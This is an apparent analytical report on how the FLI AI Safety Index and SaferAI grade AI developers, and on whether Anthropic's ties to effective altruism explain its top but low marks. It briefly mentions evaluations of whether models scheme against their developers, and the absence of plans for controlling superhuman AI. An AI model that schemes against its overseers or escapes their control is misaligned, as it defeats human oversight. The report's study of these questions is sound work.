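# What external safety ratings show about AI developers linked to effective altruism

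## The companies, the ratings and the claim being tested

Since 2024 several groups outside the AI industry have published grades for how carefully AI companies handle the dangers of their products. The main ones are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology; SaferAI, a French non-profit; and AI Lab Watch, a website by one analyst. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, has come first in all three, but its marks are low in absolute terms.

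Anthropic is also the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA's involvement in building AI may have made that work safer, but Anthropic's grade and its EA ties aren't enough to show this. That conclusion depends on a good deal more, starting with what the ties actually are.

### Effective altruism and why it took up AI

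Effective altruism (EA) began in the late 2000s with the complaint that donors rarely check what their money achieves. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities by their results. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The donations typically bought bed nets to protect people from malaria. Members of the movement choose causes by asking how much is at stake, whether extra effort can change the outcome, and how few other people are working on it. By the mid-2010s many of them had decided that advanced AI fit these criteria well. They thought it might kill everyone, and almost nobody had a job working on the problem, though it was less certain that extra effort would help.

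Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It was funding work on AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Transformer discloses that it is the magazine's main funder. The same article argues that AI safety as a field would probably not exist in its present form without EA. If so, it is hard to treat the raters as unconnected to the companies they rate.

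### Which developers are EA-linked

An EA-linked developer is an AI company with documented ties to EA through its founders, early investors, governors or staff. These ties vary in strength, and a company can be EA-linked without ever using the label. This report focuses on frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

| Developer | Tie to EA | Dates | Status |
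|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders: Dario Amodei (GiveWell guest post, 10% pledge); Ben Mann (public statement that he is an effective altruist) | 2010; 2019 | Both still at the company |
| Anthropic | Senior staff: Holden Karnofsky | Joined January 2025 | On staff in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Early investors: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried | 2021–2022 | Bankman-Fried's stake gone since 2024 |
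| Anthropic | Trustees with EA backgrounds: Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson, Paul Christiano | From 2023 | Only Shah remains |
| Anthropic | Co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth | Announced January 2026 | Stands; not specific to EA |
| OpenAI | $30 million Open Philanthropy grant, with a board seat for Karnofsky | 2017–2021 | Ended |
| OpenAI | Directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Until November 2023 | Ended |
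| Google DeepMind | Tallinn as early investor; some safety researchers active in EA | Before 2014; ongoing | Staff ties only |
| xAI | Safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, whose non-profit took Open Philanthropy money | From 2023 | Advisory role only |
| Meta | Moskovitz co-founded Facebook | 2004–2008 | No role in Meta's AI work |
| Mistral | None on record | Founded 2023 | None |

Anthropic has ties of every kind to effective altruism, OpenAI had strong ones and lost them, and the other companies have few or none. Nearly everything the ratings could show about EA-linked developers therefore depends on Anthropic.

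Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company with his sister Daniela, its president, and five other people from OpenAI. Kahn (2025) recounts in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Dario had been an early GiveWell enthusiast, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemate. Daniela married Karnofsky in 2017. Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Amanda Askell, an early employee who shapes Claude's character, have both signed the 10% pledge.

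Karnofsky's job is the tie that bears most directly on the ratings. Transformer reports that he led development of the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks, and raters score documents of this kind.

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism through its investors have weakened. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also co-founded FLI, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, a jury later convicted him of fraud, and the bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. These sums mattered a great deal to a small start-up, but they are a much weaker guide to who has influence over the company now. By late 2025 Amazon had committed $8 billion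 and Google had invested $3 billion, by Kahn's figures, and in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The 80% pledge may be one of the weaker signs of a tie to EA on the list, although it looks like the strongest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) connects it with an essay that Dario Amodei published on 26 January 2026, but people in EA had been discussing a promise of this kind since at least March 2025. Transformer put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the valuation had passed $900 billion by May. However, rich people with all kinds of views promise to give money away. Amodei's own examples of good philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the US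 government's HIV programme PEPFAR, did not come out of EA. Fortune (2026) discussed the pledge alongside his worry that AI will concentrate wealth enough to break society. The 10% pledge is better evidence of a tie because an EA organisation runs it.

OpenAI's ties to EA, by contrast, have weakened. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant funded research and also gave it influence through Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Two later directors also had EA ties: Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several EA organisations. Both voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and both left the board after he returned within the week. People still dispute whether EA played any part in the dismissal. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it, and Adam D'Angelo, a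 director with no known EA ties, also voted to dismiss him. OpenAI's remaining ties are through individual sympathisers. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, expects money from both companies' listings to reach unusual causes because many AI researchers have ties to the movement.

Only one figure compares several of the companies' ties to EA. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than double the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's Superintelligence Labs. This measure is rough, partly because three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who presumably came to hire. The registrants were also a little over 1% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 2,300 at the end of 2025. But the four rivals together employ far more people, so the gap per head must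 be wider than the raw count suggests.

### Who sits on the Trust now

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle carry EA's influence into how Anthropic is run. It has seats for five trustees and can elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when announcing a new trustee. The company picked the first trustees and the sitting trustees pick their successors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

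In March 2025 the Trust had three members, all from EA or organisations close to it. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, had been a managing director at GiveWell. Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had funded for years.

Only Shah is still a trustee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four members as of October 2026: Shah, the chair; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and Stubbs. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The share of trustees with a career in EA organisations fell from three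 out of three to one out of four in about a year and a half.

After reading the company's stock market filing, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, described the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concluded that the founders can overrule it if the employees vote with them (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The founders' shares carry 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). In early October, the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, one of which was vacant, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, held the Trust's other three seats. None of them has a known background in EA.

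Anyone who cites the Trust as proof of EA's influence over the company should therefore specify the date they are referring to. The founders are a more lasting link between EA and the company than the Trust is.

### What Anthropic says about EA

The founders, however, do not accept the label. In a March 2025 *Wired* article by Steven Levy, Daniela Amodei said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She added that the term seemed a bit outdated to her. Askell told Levy that she had met effective altruists at the company, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

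Two days later, the pseudonymous author burner2 (2025) replied with *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. burner2 set the quotations beside a list of ties much like the one above and called the company evasive. burner2 accepted that the Amodeis are free not to identify with EA, but objected that they had implied they had little connection to it, probably because the name had become a liability after Bankman-Fried's fraud. burner2 also argued that people who shade the truth about easily checked facts give others reason to doubt them on facts that are harder to check.

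burner2 is right on the facts. Daniela Amodei may well not think of herself as an effective altruist, but her husband co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions, and "not the expert" is a strange way to describe her position. She has since given a milder answer, comparing the relationship to sharing some of a party's ideology without belonging to the party. An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA replied to the post with what is probably the fairest description, that the company is far more EA-flavoured than almost any other large firm but far less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee also pointed out that much of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic comes from within EA.

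The marriages, pledges and former jobs show contact between Anthropic and effective altruism, but not how much those ties changed what the company does.

### The claim in three parts

"EA involvement made frontier AI development safer" is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

1. The EA-linked company behaves more safely than its rivals.
2. It does so because of EA.
3. The world is safer as a result.

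Most people who make the full claim belong to EA or are close to it, including some Anthropic employees. They cite the company as an example of what the movement's people and money have achieved. Others in the movement reject the claim, arguing that Anthropic's founders sped up the race to build powerful AI, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

The ratings assess the company's behaviour, but they may not measure it accurately. A score could reward a company for publishing a lot of documents when what matters is how it handles a risky model the week before launch. This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. Nobody can infer the company's behaviour from its founders' intentions either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei admits Anthropic struggles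 to reconcile safety with commercial pressure.

Crediting EA for a company's caution requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without EA. The company might be careful for other reasons, for example because business customers pay for reliability, which is how Amodei explained part of Anthropic's success to Kahn in 2025. A grade for one company's conduct also leaves out wider effects on the world. These include spillover to other companies, as when a rival copies a safety policy, and any harm from adding one more strong competitor to the race.

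### What the raters look at

Most ratings draw on a few kinds of evidence, and three terms come up constantly.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's RSP, first published in September 2023, is one example. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and lists the safeguards it must have ready once a model crosses that threshold. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not ready. Before one Claude release, Anthropic's staff feared that the model had crossed a threshold for which the company's safeguards were not yet good enough. They could weaken the model, block certain answers or hold it back. After almost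 a week of further work, the team decided that the model was less capable than feared, and the company released it a little late. A California law that Anthropic endorsed now requires developers of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to avert catastrophe.

Companies use dangerous-capability evaluations to determine which side of the threshold a model is on. Testers check whether the model could carry out an act such as a biological or cyber attack, or give serious help with one. They might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus, or have it try to break into a practice computer network, and then compare the result with what skilled people manage. A poor result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, so the effort behind a test matters as much as the score.

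A system card, also called a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests, abilities and risks. Most outsiders can see the evaluations only through this account, which the company writes itself.

Outsiders turn this material into judgements in several ways:

- FLI's AI Safety Index asks a panel of experts to give each company letter grades, working from a file of evidence on many indicators.
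- SaferAI scores what companies have committed to in writing, criterion by criterion, and reports a percentage.
- AI Lab Watch applied one analyst's checklist, with weights for how much each practice matters.
- Independent testers skip the paperwork and try the models themselves, for example by attempting to get harmful answers out of them.
- A few evaluators get inside access to a company's staff, systems or unpublished documents and write up what they find.

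## Grades from an expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024, and Anthropic has come first every time. The latest edition dates from July 2026, and FLI's homepage still listed it as current at the start of December. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed three other companies.

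Anthropic's first place looks fairly solid under FLI's method. But most of its lead over OpenAI comes from governance and openness, and none comes from testing models for dangerous abilities.

### From evidence to grade

The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. To choose them, FLI's staff started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They then looked at which companies were still investing in new frontier models, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. FLI kept DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for one more edition even though it no longer had a model in the top ten.

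The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, the effort behind them, trials with human participants, outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks on AI-made content, protection against users who retrain a model to strip out its safeguards, harmful incidents, military use |
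| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, stance on regulation |

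SaferAI devised the four Safety Frameworks indicators and gave FLI its evidence on them, though FLI's reviewers do their own grading. The indicators on harmful incidents and military use are new in 2026. Existential Safety is the most distinctive domain, since the leading governance codes don't explicitly call for company plans for existential safety. FLI included it because prominent researchers think such planning is urgent.

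FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own system cards, research papers, policies and blog posts. The staff added benchmark results, press investigations and testimony to governments. On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about things companies rarely publish. Sixteen questions deal with whistleblowing policies, and others ask about outside testing and how the company uses its models internally. Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that appears in earlier editions as Zhipu AI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't reply. It was the first time xAI hadn't replied since the index began.

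All this goes into a grading sheet for each domain, with a column for every company. In the entry on tests for biological and chemical weapons, the Anthropic column covers Claude Opus 4.7 in several paragraphs. Experts who tried to misuse the model found it good at pulling together published research but weak where a task needed a new approach. The column also lists the tests, the tools the model had and the comparisons with other models. The entry for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral is "Not Mentioned".

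The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. FLI offers these summaries as background and lets reviewers decide how much they matter.

Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains that fit their expertise, and they give each company one letter grade per domain rather than scoring the 37 indicators individually. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators. The sheets define absolute standards for the grades, so a company can rank first with a C+.

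FLI then converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the grade by about 0.3. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score whether it has four indicators or ten.

With so few graders, one person can shift a company's score. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) required at least three reviewers for each domain score. If three people grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from a B to a C, the domain score falls by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06. That effect is small, but larger than many of the differences between one edition and the next.

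### The scores over four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies. FLI has added one in each edition since.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
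| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic's last three scores are within 0.03 of each other, which is essentially no change. Its score rose more sharply earlier, from 2.13 to 2.64, but the index changed a lot between those two editions. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and its panel lost two members and gained a new one. Four of the other five companies' scores also rose, OpenAI's by more than Anthropic's. Some of Anthropic's increase may well reflect real improvement,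 but we can't tell how much from the scores.

Later editions are easier to compare. For Winter 2025, FLI dropped two robustness tests that nobody could repeat on newer models, switched to a different set of benchmarks and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. For Summer 2026, it only added two indicators. The panel has been fairly stable too. Four reviewers (Krueger, Revanur, Russell and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal) have served on every edition's panel.

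Anthropic's lead has shrunk over this period. It led second-placed Google DeepMind by 0.58 in December 2024 and OpenAI by 0.54 the following summer, but its lead in the two editions since has been a little under 0.4. That is still about one step on the scale, the distance from a B- to a C+. A single harsh grader couldn't erase the lead, because the reviewers would have to mark Anthropic down by an average of one step in every domain.

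The letter grades are less reliable than the numerical scores. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the latest edition, but its score only dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. FLI appears to round down, so OpenAI just missed the 2.3 needed for a C+. Similarly, Google DeepMind got a C+ for Risk Assessment in Winter 2025 with a score of 2.68, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. FLI is itself inconsistent about OpenAI's latest grade, giving it a C+ in the text and a C in the table directly below.

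No company has ever scored above a C+. The press seems to have understood that the ranking was secondary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the weakening of commitments across the industry and reported Anthropic's first place afterwards. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published alongside the grades, Russell said, without making an exception for Anthropic, that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

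### The domain grades and the reasons for Anthropic's

The Summer 2026 grades by domain are as follows.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
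| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, but it does print extracts from the reviewers' comments.

Anthropic's best grade is for Information Sharing. It is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both its system prompt (the standing instructions its chatbot works under) and a specification of how the model is meant to behave. OpenAI publishes a specification but no system prompt, xAI has released some system prompts, and the rest publish neither. Reviewers also found Anthropic generally constructive on AI regulation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile.

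The B for Governance & Accountability is due in large part to whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy that tells employees how to report safety concerns. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. They didn't report this of Anthropic. But even the leaders scored at or near zero on how they investigate complaints and check that the system works. Legal structure also counts in this domain, and in Winter 2025 FLI credited Anthropic for being a public benefit corporation. The reviewers were grading formal arrangements, which can be much weaker in practice, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust shows.

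In the Safety Frameworks domain, the reviewers judged Anthropic's RSP the most detailed, with clear definitions, risk tiers and an account of how each danger might arise. They liked that it names an officer responsible for it and provides for outside review of the company's risk reports and compliance. Their angriest complaint about Anthropic was that the company, which had promised to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready, now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade in the domain still rose from a C+ to a B-. Reviewers may have thought the added detail outweighed the lost promise, or different reviewers may have cared about different things.

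The B- for Current Harms rests mainly on benchmarks, standard tests of whether a model resists misuse and answers honestly. Reviewers praised Anthropic's results and its refusal to allow certain uses, such as domestic surveillance, but criticized what one called "questionable military engagements". Press reports have linked Anthropic's models to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Military use is a new indicator for all nine companies, but by FLI's account the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

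Anthropic leads every domain except Risk Assessment. FLI put OpenAI first there because it uses outside testers and tests for a range of risks that two reviewers thought was the widest. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research unaided or scheme against its developers. Another complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", so Anthropic mostly evaluates its own models.

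Anthropic has also lost an advantage in this domain. In Summer 2025, FLI praised it for running the industry's only human uplift trial, which tests whether people get further with a dangerous biological task when the model helps them. By the winter edition, Anthropic had left the trial out of its latest round of tests, and in the Summer 2026 edition no company had run one on the flagship model under review. Between those two editions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for the domain both fell from a B to a C+.

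Every company scored worst in Existential Safety. According to FLI's summary, no company scored above C- in this domain, but the highest grade in its table is D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. Reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked an explicit strategy for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. They scored above the rest because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. Several reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself, and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

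Part of this criticism is technical. Anthropic is known for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and one reviewer argued at length against relying on it. The reviewer objected that finding a dangerous tendency doesn't prevent it, and that looking inside the model leaves out the setting in which people use it. Many interpretability researchers would reply that developers have to detect a problem before they can fix it. FLI doesn't report whether other panelists agreed with the reviewer, so it is hard to know how much the objection affected the grade.

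### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

The following calculation gives a rough breakdown of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by converting each letter grade back into its number on the scale. It is not FLI's own calculation.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Existential Safety | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
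| Governance & Accountability | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Information Sharing | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **2.55** | **2.10** | **0.45** |

Both averages are lower than the published scores of 2.66 and 2.28, as expected if FLI rounds its letter grades down. Rounding lowers OpenAI's average more, so the table slightly exaggerates the gap.

Governance and Information Sharing account for 1.6 points of the 2.7-point lead, or about 60%. Current Harms accounts for another quarter, and Safety Frameworks for the rest. OpenAI lost points on Current Harms because of lawsuits over users' suicides, including one in which a family alleges that the company removed safeguards over time.

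Anthropic and OpenAI both average 1.80 if only Risk Assessment and Existential Safety are counted. These two domains are the closest to what most worries people in EA, which is whether a developer knows how dangerous its models are and has a plan for controlling them. Each company must be slightly ahead in one of the two, because FLI says that OpenAI leads Risk Assessment and Anthropic leads the other five domains. Given the width of the grade bands, their true averages could differ by up to about 0.2 in either direction.

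The comparison depends on which domains are included. Safety frameworks also concern catastrophic risk, and adding that domain puts Anthropic back ahead of OpenAI, by 2.10 to 1.97. Anthropic's lead is clear on the total but small or absent on the domains that deal most directly with catastrophe.

Governance and openness are safety measures too. A whistleblowing policy might be the only way a hidden problem becomes known, and outsiders can't check a model's behaviour against a specification they have never seen. But these measures help only if they work when needed, and the grade mostly reflects whether they exist. On this evidence, Anthropic is more open than OpenAI and has better formal governance, but the index gives no reason to think it is better at finding out what its models can do.

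### Why FLI leaves the weights to the experts

FLI says it sets no fixed weights so that reviewers can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. In Summer 2025 it added that judging cutting-edge practices requires a flexible method that can weigh what companies have done against what they have only said.

There is a good case for letting reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. With a fixed formula, FLI would have to decide in advance how many points a reward scheme for finding flaws is worth compared with a trial on human volunteers. Some indicators are plainly less important than others. The ten under Information Sharing include whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed an FLI statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. With equal weights, each of these would count for as much as a company's record of reporting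 serious incidents to governments. A sensible reviewer can give them almost no weight. Companies would also find it harder to collect easy points, because they don't know in advance what a reviewer will care about.

Nobody outside the panel can trace a grade back to the evidence. Two reviewers might both give Anthropic a C+ for Risk Assessment, one because of weak external testing and the other because of a narrow list of risks. When the panel changes, so does the weight given to each indicator, and no one can see by how much. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping grades consistent, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. The first panel came mainly from academia, which FLI said would reduce conflicts of interest with industry. That may well reduce financial conflicts, but two professors can still weigh the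 same indicator differently.

FLI gives each of the six domains a sixth of the total weight, so a reviewer who thinks that the lack of any plan for controlling superhuman AI should outweigh everything else can't express this in the overall grade. Anthropic's D+ for Existential Safety lowers its overall grade no more than a D+ for Information Sharing would. FLI explains why it leaves reviewers free within domains but doesn't explain why the domains should count equally.

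### What the index can't see

The biggest limitation FLI acknowledges is the index's reliance on public information. Companies choose what to disclose, so reviewers often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just hasn't disclosed good ones. For example, xAI skipped the survey in 2026, and its grades fell from a D to an F for Governance & Accountability and from a C to a D for Information Sharing. The lower grades may reflect less responsible practices or only less disclosure.

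On the whole, this probably favours companies that disclose more, but disclosure can also expose them to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to reveal how its outside testing fits with its internal use of models, and it disclosed that some testing had finished only after a period of broad use by staff. FLI told OpenAI to assess the risks of such use earlier. Companies that did not reveal this received no equivalent criticism, though their practice could easily be worse.

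FLI also has to assume that official statements are true because it can't check them independently, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. This matters a lot for Anthropic, since much of its advantage comes from what it publishes about itself. If a system card overstates how thorough a test was, the panel has no reliable way to find out.

The index omits some important things. Reviewers don't assess how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole these could run the model without most of the company's safeguards. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on this security, so FLI looks instead at how they assess their models' ability to help with cyberattacks, which is a different question. Safety culture is also hard to see from outside, and FLI says that its focus on documents may undervalue it. No edition directly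 measures whether staff feel able to delay a launch, which could matter more than any published policy.

FLI chooses indicators that have enough public evidence to judge and that show visible differences between companies. This makes sense for a comparison, but a practice that every company keeps secret is likely to be left out, however much it matters. The Current Harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, so FLI thinks it probably understates the real harm, such as the effects of chatbots on users' mental health.

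FLI publishes no margin of error for its grades and doesn't give the number of reviewers behind each domain score. It also doesn't test whether companies with higher grades go on to have fewer accidents. Such a link would be the most direct evidence that the grades measure safety.

The index also doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed, though there are signs that they did. When a company had neither a whistleblowing policy nor any reported retaliation, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record. A C+ for Anthropic could mean that every reviewer thought the company was mediocre, or that half would have given it a B+ and the rest a D+. Confidentiality may encourage reviewers to be frank, but FLI could preserve it and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain.

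## Scores for written commitments: SaferAI

SaferAI's scores avoid one weakness of FLI's index because readers can trace them back to the evidence. The non-profit marks each company's safety framework against 65 fixed criteria and publishes its reasons for every mark. In its March 2026 results, Anthropic comes first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%.

That is effectively a tie. Both companies scored well above the other ten that SaferAI rated, with Anthropic doing better on governance and OpenAI on identifying and analysing risks. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the March figures may be out of date.

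### Why SaferAI reads only the frameworks

SaferAI first rated companies in 2024, on a scale up to five, where a grade above four counted as strong risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was still far from that level. For that round, SaferAI considered everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers.

In 2025 SaferAI narrowed the ratings to safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a framework commits a company to future actions, while a system card or a paper may only describe what the company did once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model freely to see what goes wrong. If its current framework doesn't mention this, a rater can't tell whether the company still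 does it. Large companies also publish more, so counting every document could favour them. System cards differ so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that SaferAI found them hard to mark consistently.

Under the narrower scope, a company gets no credit for a careful test that it ran and reported in a system card, unless its framework promises such tests. The change also makes the two rounds hard to compare, so Anthropic's lower score in the second doesn't prove that the company got worse.

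SaferAI scores the twelve companies that promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and AI developers, and then published one. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, made the promise but hadn't published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. FLI gives the four companies named here low grades, but SaferAI leaves them out, so SaferAI's lowest-scoring company isn't necessarily the worst in the industry.

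### How a policy becomes a percentage

The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that SaferAI had adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under this scheme, a company first works out how its models could cause serious harm. It then sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm.

Since nobody can measure that risk directly, the company needs two kinds of indirect measure. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous a model is, for example by its score on a hacking test. Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get round them. The company decides in advance how strong the safeguards must be at each level of danger, and it pauses if they fall short. The scheme also requires clear rules about who makes these decisions and who checks them.

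SaferAI sorts its 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Example of a criterion | Marks for that criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | The company explains why it leaves certain risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got more than 10% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | It defines its risk tolerance for every risk, at least in words | Meta got 75% for listing the outcomes it must prevent; Google DeepMind got 10% |
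| Risk treatment | It commits to testing its models at set intervals | Anthropic got 100% for tying tests to both elapsed time and growth in computing power; seven companies got 10% or less |
| Risk governance | It has an executive in charge of risk | Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer; nine companies got 0% |

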